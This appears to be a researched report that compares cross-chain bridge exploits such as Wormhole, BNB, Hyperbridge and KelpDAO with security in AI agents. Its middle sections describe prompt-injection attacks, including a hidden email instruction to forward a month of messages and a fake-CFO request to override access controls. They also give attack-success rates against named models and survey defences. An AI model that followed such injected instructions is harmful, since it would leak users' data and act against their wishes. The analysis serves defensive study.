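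The fix was to use a newer Solana function that confirms the account's identity before reading it. Solana's developers had marked the old function as obsolete in October 2021, more than three months before the theft. Wormhole's developers wrote the update on 13 January and opened a request to merge it on 2 February, 53 minutes before the attacker minted the tokens. *Missing Sysvar Account Check*, part of a guide for developers by the security firm Trail of Bits, says that Wormhole had caught the problem but did not update its deployed contracts in time. The attacker may have learned of the flaw from the public fix, though the timing doesn't prove it.

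### BNB Token Hub, October 2022

BNB Token Hub linked two chains from the same project, BNB Beacon Chain and BNB Smart Chain. It worked as a light client. A contract on Smart Chain tracked Beacon Chain's root, and each message needed a proof against that root.

Verichains' *Binance Chain Bridge Exploitation Writeup* traces the flaw to a feature that saved time by proving several neighbouring records at once. Each step in a proof had one slot for a hash joining from the left and another for a hash joining from the right, and a proper proof filled only one. If both were full, the code ignored the right-hand slot when it calculated the root, but another part of the check still relied on that slot's contents. In the four-record tree, this would be like accepting a proof for C and D together when only C had affected the root. Because C was genuine, the root would match whatever D contained.

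The contract verified that the proof led to the right root, but not that the root covered the record the contract was about to act on. BNB Chain (2022) called the attack a "sophisticated forging of the low level proof" in a common library.

The attacker withdrew 2 million BNB in two equal parts. Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained* values the BNB at about $566 million, of which about $137 million reached other chains before the validators halted Smart Chain. Zellic's *Binance Bridge Hack in Layman’s Terms* puts the amount that reached other chains at about $100 million, and Verichains puts it at about $90 million. Most lists of bridge hacks give the full amount, which overstates what the attacker could spend.

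Verichains suggested rejecting any proof with both slots full, or changing the calculation to use both. BNB Chain's *github bnb-chain/bsc v1.1.16* (2022), the release note for an urgent patch, lists a corrected hash check and a new check on block headers. The patch also restricted who could act as a relayer. In October 2022, BNB Chain also proposed moving to a different standard for these proofs, ICS23. The faulty library seems to have come from Cosmos, a toolkit for building blockchains, and Zellic notes that Cosmos itself already used ICS23 for validation.

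### Hyperbridge, April 2026

In February 2026, the TechCabal news article *The crypto industry has lost billions to bridge hacks* reported Hyperbridge's argument against bridges that depend on committees. Hyperbridge argued that chains should verify each other directly because people who hold keys can lose or misuse them. Hyperbridge's proof check failed two months later.

Hyperbridge connects Polkadot with Ethereum and similar chains. It stores records in a Merkle Mountain Range, a row of Merkle trees that can grow without rebuilding the older ones. Whoever submits a message also states its position and the number of records in the structure. Verichains' *How a Missing Bounds Check Led to $237K Exploit on Hyperbridge* found that the code never checked whether the position was inside the structure. If it was outside, the calculation skipped the message and returned a value supplied by the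 submitter, so the result could match the genuine root whatever the message contained.

Like BNB Token Hub's check, Hyperbridge's failed to establish whether the committed data contained the record. A genuine record had produced the matching root at BNB Token Hub, whereas the Hyperbridge forgery required no genuine record.

One attacker used a forged message to take control of the contract for bridged DOT, Polkadot's currency, and minted about a billion tokens. The tokens had a face value of about $1.26 billion at the price Verichains uses, but selling them brought in only about $237,000 because the market for bridged DOT had so little liquidity.

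Hyperbridge later raised its loss estimate to about $2.5 million, the figure Samiha and colleagues use. Blockport's *Hyperbridge revises April hack loss to about $2.5M* explains that the new total includes losses from incentive pools on four chains. A post on Polkadot's forum, *Independent On-Chain Investigation* (2026), traced about $845,000 to two attackers. The first attacker took about $573,000 of the bridge's ether without minting any tokens. Much of the loss therefore came from something other than the billion DOT, though reports often mention the two figures together.

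The fix was one line of code that rejects any position outside the structure. Blockport reports that the faulty code was more than two years old.

### Why audits and tests miss such faults

Auditors examine a defined piece of code and usually assume that the software it depends on works correctly. When OpenZeppelin audited changes to the system that follows Ethereum's consensus, it assumed that the original implementation was sound. Likewise, OpenZeppelin's *SP1 and USP Changes Audit* states that the security of messages depends on an external verifier being correct. These limits are reasonable, and OpenZeppelin states them openly, but users who hear that a bridge has passed an audit may not know that the auditors assumed its central check was correct.

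That assumption can be wrong. OpenZeppelin's first audit concerned software that runs on SP1, Succinct's proof system. *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct’s SP1 zkVM*, by the engineering firm LambdaClass, describes two bugs in SP1 that together let a dishonest prover prove false statements. LambdaClass blames the complexity of the code and believes that business decisions are rushing such systems into use.

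The faults at Wormhole, BNB Token Hub and Hyperbridge all involved code outside the bridge's main contract. Wormhole called a function from Solana's toolkit, BNB Token Hub used a library that seems to have come from Cosmos, and Hyperbridge used a library that its own developers maintained as a shared component. An auditor who read only the main contract would have seen a call to a verification function and might have assumed the function worked.

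Ordinary tests have a different weakness, because developers mostly test with messages from honest software, which never gives a position outside the structure. Verichains argues that fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, would have exposed Hyperbridge's flaw immediately. This seems right, because a single bad number was enough to trigger it. BNB Token Hub's flaw would probably have been harder to find by chance, because two parts of the proof had to be wrong in matching ways.

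Tests can also contain the same sort of mistake as the code. In an earlier Hyperbridge flaw, published in January 2025, a missing "not" made the verifier reject valid signatures and accept invalid ones. A test with one valid message should have caught that. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-5577 · Unknown · Hyperbridge +1* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, the integration tests missed it because the developers had set up the prover wrongly too. The tests passed because the prover's error matched the verifier's.

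Long use does not show that a check is sound, either. On the day of the Hyperbridge theft, Polkadot's developers merged a fix for a similar fault that had been in their own code for 700 days. *Relay Chain Vulnerability* (2026), another post on Polkadot's forum, says that a forged proof could have led the network to punish validators for offences they had not committed. It adds that an earlier repair to a proof check in the same codebase had introduced a new bug, which would have allowed unlimited minting through a different bridge. The developers fixed that bug too.

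### What a formal specification can add

A formal specification states mathematically what a program must do. For a Merkle check, it might require that the contract accept a message only if the message is in the data behind the root. Engineers can then try to prove that the code meets this requirement for every possible input, on the standard assumption that nobody can break the hash function. Such a proof would have ruled out the faults at both BNB Token Hub and Hyperbridge. Testing can find violations of the requirement, but it can rule them out only if the testers try every input.

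But the proof covers only what the specification states. Engineers could have proved that the Verus bridge handled every signature correctly, and it would still have paid out $11.58 million for a cent if the specification did not require payouts to match deposits. At Wormhole, a proof that assumed the system account was genuine would have missed the bridge's failure to check it.

In *Hedge Funds on a Swamp*, Azad, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to set out such requirements for bridges in general. They treat bridge security as a problem of transferring data safely and define three basic conditions for it, one of which they call cross-chain causality. They also analysed contracts from 13 bridge protocols and transactions from real attacks, and found recurring flaws in access control, assumptions about validators and verification logic. Specifying only the verification logic would not address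 flaws in the other two areas.

A proof also covers only one version of the code with one set of settings. It would not have protected Nomad, which lost about $190 million in August 2022 after a faulty upgrade, or helped Wormhole's users while the corrected code was waiting to be deployed.

Developers could apply the methods from these bridge analyses to parts of an agent's software. They can specify and test the code that checks a signature on a tool's reply or compares a payment with a spending limit. The hardest check to adapt is whether a sender is allowed to make a particular request. Developers can list in advance what each kind of bridge message may request, but an email has no field marking which of its sentences are requests.

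## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

Anyone who can email a user can also send text to the user's agent. In a prompt injection, some of that text is worded as an instruction, and the model follows it as if the user had given it.

Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. (A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model.) An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand people. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to this kind of attack.

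### Injection, jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes

The forwarding attack is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction reaches the model through a tool. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. OpenAI makes this distinction in its tests of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect injection matters more here, because it crosses the boundary between an agent and its tools, and the user is usually the victim.

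Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. But an injected instruction can ask for something the agent would be right to do if the user asked, such as forwarding email. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little against injection, since such a request is harmful only because of who made it.

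An agent can also make a mistake without any attack. If Dana writes that she is free on Friday but not before eleven, and the agent books ten, it has misread her message. If someone impersonates Dana and proposes a false time, an agent that books it is following its user's instruction but relying on false information. The impersonation is closer to the KelpDAO theft, in which a verifier approved a false report, than to prompt injection.

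### What a signature on the email would prove

Suppose the agent has searched for Dana's message and the mail server has replied. Most of the checks that a bridge must make on a message also work on this reply. The encrypted connection shows that the reply came from the mail server and that nobody altered it on the way. The reply answers this client's request, so it has reached the right destination. A serial number and an expiry time could show that it is not an old reply sent again.

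The remaining check is whether the sender is authorized to make this request. The mail server is allowed to return mail, and Dana is allowed to propose a time, but neither is allowed to have a month of messages forwarded. The model's input has no enforced mark separating the user's instructions from text the user only asked it to read.

Older software often marks which text is an instruction and which is data. Wallarm's *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary* gives the example of prepared statements in databases. A programmer sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command, even if it looks like one. A model reads tool descriptions, tool responses and the user's instructions in one context window, and Wallarm sees no structural distinction between them. That claim is slightly too strong, since applications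 commonly label each block of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. But the label is only more text for the model to read, so the model can still follow an instruction inside a block labelled as tool output.

The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP treats these as two separate problems. The information sheet is for organisations that build or run MCP systems, and its main criticism is that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. It recommends signing messages and guarding against replay, which protects against someone who forges, changes or repeats a message between two components.

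The NSA also recommends that software never implicitly trust the output of a tool or a model, even one the organisation has already vetted, and that it treat each output as untrusted input to the next step, because one agent's output often becomes another's input. For example, an agent that summarises a web page might copy an instruction from the page into its summary, and a second agent might then read the summary as a prompt. Signing the summary would not expose the copied instruction, because the first agent's signature would still be valid.

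The NSA's remedies for this second problem are much less exact than a signature check. They include length limits, scans for forbidden keywords, and software meant to detect injected instructions. The NSA also advises developers to block or restrict forwarding of parameters whose source is ambiguous, and it warns that security proxies that understand MCP traffic are still at an early stage. Keyword scans seem particularly weak, since an injected request to forward messages can use the same words as an ordinary office email.

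### How often the attacks succeed

The most detailed recent figures come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. Each is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

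Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in graphical computer use, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category nearest to the calendar example.

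Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and chose which models to include. It left out models that people had attacked in the competitions, which is reasonable because those attacks were tailored to them. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to injection, although other safety filters passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. Attacks succeeded about as often in those runs as in the rest.

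Even a 0.1% success rate matters for an attack that is so easy to repeat. If that rate held for real email, an attacker who wrote to a thousand inboxes could expect to compromise about one agent. The real rate is probably higher or lower, because real attackers don't draw from Gray Swan's list and real users have different tools and safeguards.

Another weakness of fixed lists of attacks, which Anthropic itself points out, is that a defence that does well against known attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Gray Swan therefore also trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it against newer Claude models, with 200 attempts at each scenario.

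| Model, with extended reasoning on | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios broken, of 40 | Scenarios broken with probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 | 11 |

The probes in the last column are programs that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. They cut the attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded in almost half the scenarios.

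The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did best of the three on the fixed attacks, but the trained attacker's attempts succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than all three in the second test, with 7 scenarios broken without probes. The second test covers only coding, which may explain a little of the difference but not much, since Fable 5.1's rate on the benchmark's own coding attacks was just 0.3%. A buyer who looked only at the fixed benchmark would misjudge which model is hardest to attack.

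The second test is deliberately harsh because it gives the attacking program two advantages that real attackers usually lack. The program had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, and nobody noticed or stopped it after a hundred failures.

Attack success rates also change when the benchmark changes. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the Fable 5.1 card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate is 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The new attacks are the most likely reason for the increases, though the second round also ran with the filters that pass some requests to an older model.

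In an August 2026 update, OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by an automated attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic. The roughly 75-fold gap suggests that instructions hidden in data are much harder to resist than a user's open attempt to override the rules, although the two sets of attacks may not be equally strong. Both figures are attack success rates in test environments and do not measure the odds of a real breach.

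Companies measure resistance to injected instructions differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and scored the model's robustness instead of the attacker's success. Anthropic gave separate rates for attempts and for scenarios, with and without safeguards. Its browser agent with Opus 4.8 followed injected instructions in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them.

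Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6, an older model, through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some scenarios must therefore have been far harder to break than others, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular use of an agent.

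The Decoder reported no successful attacks against Opus 5's browser agent across 129 scenarios. That is an improvement on Opus 4.8, but Anthropic explains that its current browser tests reuse attacks written against an older model, Opus 4.7. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

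Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported for it in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

All these tests compare models, but the software around the model matters too. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) put one older model, Qwen2.5-32B, into eight agent designs and attacked each in 14 ways over long conversations about 91 research questions. It counted a break when the record showed the agent crossing a boundary, such as using a forbidden tool or treating outside text as a command from someone with authority. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Turning off lasting memory reduced some kinds of break by up to 35%.

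The comparison between designs is more useful than the rates themselves, because many of the 14 attacks are not injections in the narrow sense and the injection figures are inconsistent. Puppala and colleagues state that prompt-based attacks stayed below 20%, but they also report that direct injection succeeded against each of the eight designs in at least 30% of runs. With the model held constant, one design broke nearly twice as often as another, which is a reason to look for protection outside the model as well as inside it.

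### Training a model to rank its instructions

The most widely used defence trains the model to prioritise instructions by their source. Developers rank their own standing instructions first, then the user's, then anything that arrives through a tool. They write or generate training examples in which a lower-ranking text contradicts a higher-ranking one, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore its user. During training, they reward the model for continuing the user's task as if the email had contained no order. They also include examples in which the lower-ranking instruction is compatible with the higher one, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything it reads.

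Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described this method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported that the model's defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. The training also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, say the method makes models more robust but still leaves them vulnerable, and more recent figures support this. Training now enables the best models to resist most injections without the help of a probe or filter, but an attacker who is allowed enough attempts still gets through.

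Robustness also does not improve with every new model. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against injection. A company that tests its agent with one model cannot assume that the agent will be at least as safe with the next version.

A correctly built validity check on a bridge has practically no chance of accepting a false statement, and a bridge that accepted one forged message in a thousand would be drained within a day. Trained priority is a weaker check, since a single attack attempt on the fixed benchmark succeeds against Fable 5.1 about one time in a thousand. It is useful because it reduces the number of attacks that other controls have to catch, but an agent cannot rely on it as much as a bridge relies on its verifier.

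### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A second approach accepts that the model may follow whatever it reads, and keeps the model that makes the plan from reading anything untrusted. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It would handle Dana's email roughly as follows:

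1. One model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program: search for Dana's latest email about Thursday, extract the time she proposes, and move the meeting to that time.
2. An ordinary interpreter, which contains no model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs to know what the email means, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and it must answer in a set form, in this case a date and time.
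4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against rules that someone wrote in advance.

If the email contains an instruction to forward a month of messages, the second model may well try to follow it. But that model can't call the mail tool and can return only a date and time. The planning model never receives the email, and the program has no step that forwards anything.

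CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with guaranteed security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel. The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot change the plan or break the rules, however clever the attack is. A seven-point drop is fairly small for that guarantee, at least on tasks like these.

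CaMeL would limit an agent more if its user often made requests like "deal with whatever Dana is asking for", because the plan would then depend on the email and nobody could write it in advance. An attacker can also still influence the values the plan uses. An email can lead the second model to return the wrong time, and the interpreter will put that time in the calendar unless a rule forbids it. A user can still be misled into acting on a false summary. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they approve them with little thought.

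CaMeL gives an agent a set of steps that an incoming message cannot change, as bridges have always had. The CaMeL paper draws on older ideas in software security and does not mention bridges, but the two designs are close enough to share a similar weakness, which is that the fixed steps may omit a necessary check. The Verus bridge, for example, overpaid because no rule compared the payout with the deposit.

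### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL's fourth step is a form of information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s that can also be used without a complete plan. The software attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether an outsider could have influenced it and one for who is allowed to see it. When the software combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Before a tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a rule. The rule might let an outsider's email determine the time of a meeting but not the address the agent sends private files to.

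A model mixes everything it reads, so once Dana's email is in the context window, nobody can tell which of the model's later words it influenced. All of those words must then be labeled untrusted, which would leave an agent that has read a single email able to do almost nothing important.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) addresses this with a planner called Fides, which can put a tool's result in a variable that the main model doesn't see. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. This keeps the main context trusted for longer. The paper reports that Fides completes a broad range of AgentDojo tasks while enforcing its rules. When untrusted text has to determine what happens next, the software must either refuse the task or involve the user.

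Lee and Lee, who study how companies can share trade documents with agents at the Korea Trade Network, measured a simpler use of labels. Their software attaches sensitivity labels to the fields of a record, and a gateway between the tool and the model removes the fields that the data's owner has protected. With the gateway, protected fields reached the model in none of the 105 test cases. When the rule protecting them was only in the prompt, they reached it in all 105, as expected, because the tool returned the whole record and the rule applied only to what the model did with it.

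But the gateway covers only the fields that someone has named. In seven further cases, protected values appeared outside those fields, and all seven reached the model. Such labels work well for the structured parts of a record but much less well for free text, such as emails, where attackers hide instructions.

### Taking tools away

The simplest design limits what a misled model can do. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. An administrator tags each tool with a subject, such as payments or analytics, and writes a policy for which roles may use the tools in each subject. The agent carries a signed token that states its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only the tools its role allows, so the model never sees the rest. The proxy checks again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model names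 one that was not on the list.

Uppala compared this with telling the model what it may not use. The test used 200 hostile tasks, each designed to make the agent use a tool outside its role. In one, the user claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund.

| Model | No rule given | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
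|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool. Lee and Lee misreport the range of 48.5% to 68.5% as the result of control by prompt alone, but the models in those runs had received no rule at all. When the prompt contained the rules, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%. Uppala's abstract makes this mistake easy, because it describes the models in the higher range as "explicitly instructed not to" use the tools.

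The 0% is more a result of the design than an experimental finding, because a model cannot pick a tool that isn't on its list and the proxy would block the call anyway. The rates for the prompt are probably too pessimistic for current agents, since all three models are small or old and the test forced them to choose a tool even when the right response was to decline. Uppala also ran 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy and let the models decline. These requests differed from the hostile tasks, but with only the rule in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of them. Qwen made no call in only 35% of cases with the rule and in 86% with the tools removed, so the proxy clearly helped for that model.

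The effect on legitimate work is unclear. On 140 permitted tasks, replacing the prompt rule with the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's rate hardly changed, but it was under 20%, which is too low to draw much from. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so the differences must come from how each model reacts to a shorter list of tools.

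The larger problem is that Uppala's tasks are mostly hostile requests from the user, whereas an indirect injection can do damage with tools that the agent is supposed to have. An assistant that answers email, for example, needs a tool that sends email. Lee and Lee's tests with live models give some evidence of how much this matters. Agents leaked protected information in 56 of 219 hostile trials when the rule was in the prompt, and in 54 of 219 when the software filtered the list of tools. Almost all legitimate tasks succeeded either way. Filtering barely reduced the leaks because they went through tools that there was good reason to allow.

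Filtering is still useful. If an agent's only job is to move meetings, its owner can leave out the tool that sends mail, and the forwarding attack then fails whatever the model does. Filtering prevents exactly the actions it removes, so the remaining risk depends on which tools the job requires and what the agent's credentials allow. A permitted tool with very broad credentials can do a great deal of harm. Uppala also assumes that the token's issuer and the list of tools are trustworthy, so the proxy gives no protection against a tool whose description contains the injection.

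### Whether signing reaches the problem

Signing messages, the standard remedy in bridges, does not stop prompt injection. The attacker in Anthropic's example writes from an ordinary email account and forges nothing. If the mail server signed its reply and the agent checked the signature correctly, the hidden instruction would still reach the agent, with proof that nobody had tampered with it. An instruction planted in an agent's memory would also pass the signature check if the software signed its own notes.

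Signatures protect a bridge more than they protect an agent. A bridge's contract would treat an instruction in the recipient field as a badly formed address, so the signature only has to establish who filled in the fields. An agent passes the signed text to a model, which may treat any sentence as an instruction. The signature therefore establishes who sent the text but doesn't limit what the text can make the agent do.

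Signing is still useful in agents. It stops an attacker positioned between two components from inserting text, which is the threat that concerns the NSA. It also supports designs that work outside the model. A "from the mail server" label is unreliable if another program can impersonate the mail server, and Uppala's proxy needs the signature on the agent's token to determine which tools to offer. In both cases, ordinary code checks the signature and then restricts what can happen next. Merely telling the model that a message has a valid signature doesn't provide this protection, because an attacker can add the same statement to the context window.

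## Genuine approvals of false reports

A valid signature on the report that Alice deposited 10 tokens shows that the report is authentic, meaning that the verifier signed it and nobody has altered it since, but the report could still be false.

Wormhole's contract accepted a message that the Guardians had never signed. At Qubit and KelpDAO, the reports did come from the right parties, and the destination contracts checked them as designed, but the reported events had not happened. False information can mislead an agent in the same way, without the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

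### A deposit at Qubit that moved no money

Qubit was a lending service on BNB Smart Chain with a lock-and-mint bridge from Ethereum. In January 2022, an attacker got the bridge's Ethereum contract to emit deposit events without depositing anything. A relayer reported the events to BNB Smart Chain, where a second contract minted tokens meant to represent locked ether. The attacker then used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $80 million in other assets.

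The contract had one function for depositing ether and another for depositing other tokens, but the token function still accepted the placeholder address that stood for ether. There was no token contract at that address, so the instruction to collect the deposit did nothing, and the code treated the absence of an error as success. It never checked whether the bridge's balance had gone up.

Qubit's relayer correctly reported that the contract had emitted a deposit event. Adding independent relayers would not have helped, because they would have read the same event and agreed. The fix had to be in the deposit contract, which could have compared its balance before and after the transfer. Qubit probably accounts for most of the $90.5 million that Samiha and colleagues attribute to event injection.

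### How KelpDAO's verifier came to sign a false event

At KelpDAO, the source chain's records were correct, but the verifier received a false copy of them. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. Its bridge held rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and released it when someone burned the same amount on another chain. For transfers from Unichain, a rollup, the contract required approval from one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran. On 18 April 2026, the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a burn that never happened.

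The security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike attribute the theft to North Korea. LayerZero Labs traces the attack to 6 March, when the attackers deceived one of its developers and gained access to the developer's accounts. By mid-April, they had altered two of LayerZero's RPC nodes, the servers that supplied the verifier with data about Unichain. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) reports that the altered nodes sent false data only to the verifier and correct data to everyone else, including the company's monitoring tools.

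The verifier also used unaltered RPC nodes run by an outside provider. The attackers flooded these nodes with traffic until the verifier could no longer reach them. The verifier's software was designed to handle outages by switching to the nodes that still responded, and only the two altered nodes were left. The theft took place at 17:35 UTC, which was 65 minutes after the flood began according to the company's full report, or 15 minutes after according to its first statement.

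The verifier was itself a committee of three signers, two of whom had to sign a message to approve it. Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026) found that two had signed the false message. An attacker would have had to steal two keys to forge that approval, but one false data feed misled both signers.

The message looked normal on Ethereum because it named the right sender and carried the next serial number in the sequence. Data from other RPC providers would have shown it was false. Hypernative found no matching burn on Unichain and only about 49 rsETH on the whole chain, so nobody could have burned 116,500 there.

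### Which of the five layers held

LayerZero Labs divides the defences into five layers and says how each one performed.

| Layer | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent verifiers required | KelpDAO | Failed: there was only one, so no other verifier could disagree |
| Waiting for the source chain to confirm the event | Verifier's operator | Made useless: the false data showed an event that was already confirmed |
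| Custody of the signing keys | Verifier's operator | Held: the attackers did not obtain the keys |
| Protection of the signing service and its data | Verifier's operator | Failed: two nodes were altered and the others were unreachable |
| Signature check on the destination chain | Contract | Held: the signatures were valid |

The two layers that establish authenticity worked. The signing keys stayed with their owner, and the contract recognised genuine signatures. The waiting period was supposed to help establish truth, but the verifier counted confirmations using the same altered nodes, so a longer wait would not have helped. According to the report, the signing service was designed on the assumption that its RPC nodes were honest.

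LayerZero Labs wrote this assessment during a public dispute with KelpDAO over who was to blame, and the table attributes the first failure to KelpDAO. But the table also includes a serious failure by LayerZero Labs, and the other published analyses agree on the main facts.

### The dispute over the single verifier

LayerZero called the theft a "direct consequence" of KelpDAO's choice to rely on one verifier. It said it advised all customers to use several and had given KelpDAO the same advice. KelpDAO replied on 20 April that it had used the default in LayerZero's documentation. Unchained reported that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024, and that KelpDAO said it had never received a specific recommendation there to change the setting.

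In May, KelpDAO published screenshots of its messages with LayerZero. In one, a LayerZero employee writes "No problem on using defaults either" and mentions that KelpDAO may have wanted a custom verifier setup. CoinDesk (2026) could not authenticate the screenshot. If it is genuine, it slightly supports both sides, since the employee accepts the default but also raises the alternative.

KelpDAO also blamed LayerZero for the breach itself, because the attackers had got in through servers that LayerZero ran. According to yyctrader, in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, KelpDAO said the verifier had signed two more forged transactions, together worth over $100 million, which failed only because KelpDAO had paused its contracts.

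Later that month, LayerZero Labs added that KelpDAO had reduced its required verifiers from two to one. If so, KelpDAO did more than leave a default in place. Unchained reported that the researcher Banteg could not prove which setting KelpDAO had first deployed, but observed that LayerZero's default was the setup that LayerZero's own post-mortem criticised. Both companies could be right, for example if KelpDAO switched from two verifiers to the default.

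The setting was common. The data company Dune examined about 2,665 application contracts that had been active on LayerZero in the previous 90 days. In figures quoted by ForkLog, 47% had a minimum of one verifier, 45% had two, and about 5% had three or more. This suggests that roughly 1,250 contracts had a weakness like KelpDAO's, though Dune did not count the money in them, and many may have held very little. The much smaller figure that LayerZero (2026) has cited, 0.14%, is the share of applications that lost money in the attack.

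In the same 8 May update, LayerZero said it had "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. That seems fair. Although KelpDAO could have required a second verifier and had the most to lose, LayerZero Labs could see which applications relied on its verifier alone and could have refused to sign for them, as it does now.

KelpDAO announced in May that it would move rsETH to a Chainlink system that requires at least 16 independent node operators, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* (2026). How much protection the other 15 operators add beyond the first depends on what the operators have in common.

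### How much a second verifier adds

Suppose each of two verifiers would approve a false message one time in 100, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both approve the same false message is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. But if they read the source chain through the same RPC provider, and all their failures come from that provider's data, they always fail together, and the chance is one in 100, the same as with a single verifier.

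Most real arrangements are somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that the shared data is false, in which case both verifiers fail. Let *q* be the chance that a verifier fails independently when the data is sound. The chance that both fail is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*². In the table below, each verifier still fails one time in 100 overall, and only the share of failures caused by the shared data changes.

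| Share of each verifier's failures caused by the common data | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| A tenth | 1 in 925 |
| Half | 1 in 199 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if only a tenth of two verifiers' failures have a common cause, the two are about 11 times as likely to fail together as multiplying their individual failure probabilities suggests. An attacker may raise the risk further by finding and targeting whatever the verifiers share.

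Shared dependencies can be hard to see. LayerZero described the two altered nodes as independent because they ran on separate server clusters with no direct connection, but the attackers reached both with one developer's access. The attackers got around the outside provider, a more independent source, by making it unreachable. The software carried on without it, so the outage left the check less independent.

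There was a sensible reason for that design. If a bridge needs two verifiers and each is offline 1% of the time, transfers will be stuck about 2% of the time. One compromise is to require approval from any two of three verifiers. With independent failures at the rates above, at least two of the three would approve a false message about once in 3,400 times. That is about three times the forgery risk of requiring both of two verifiers, but transfers would be stuck about 0.03% of the time instead of 2%.

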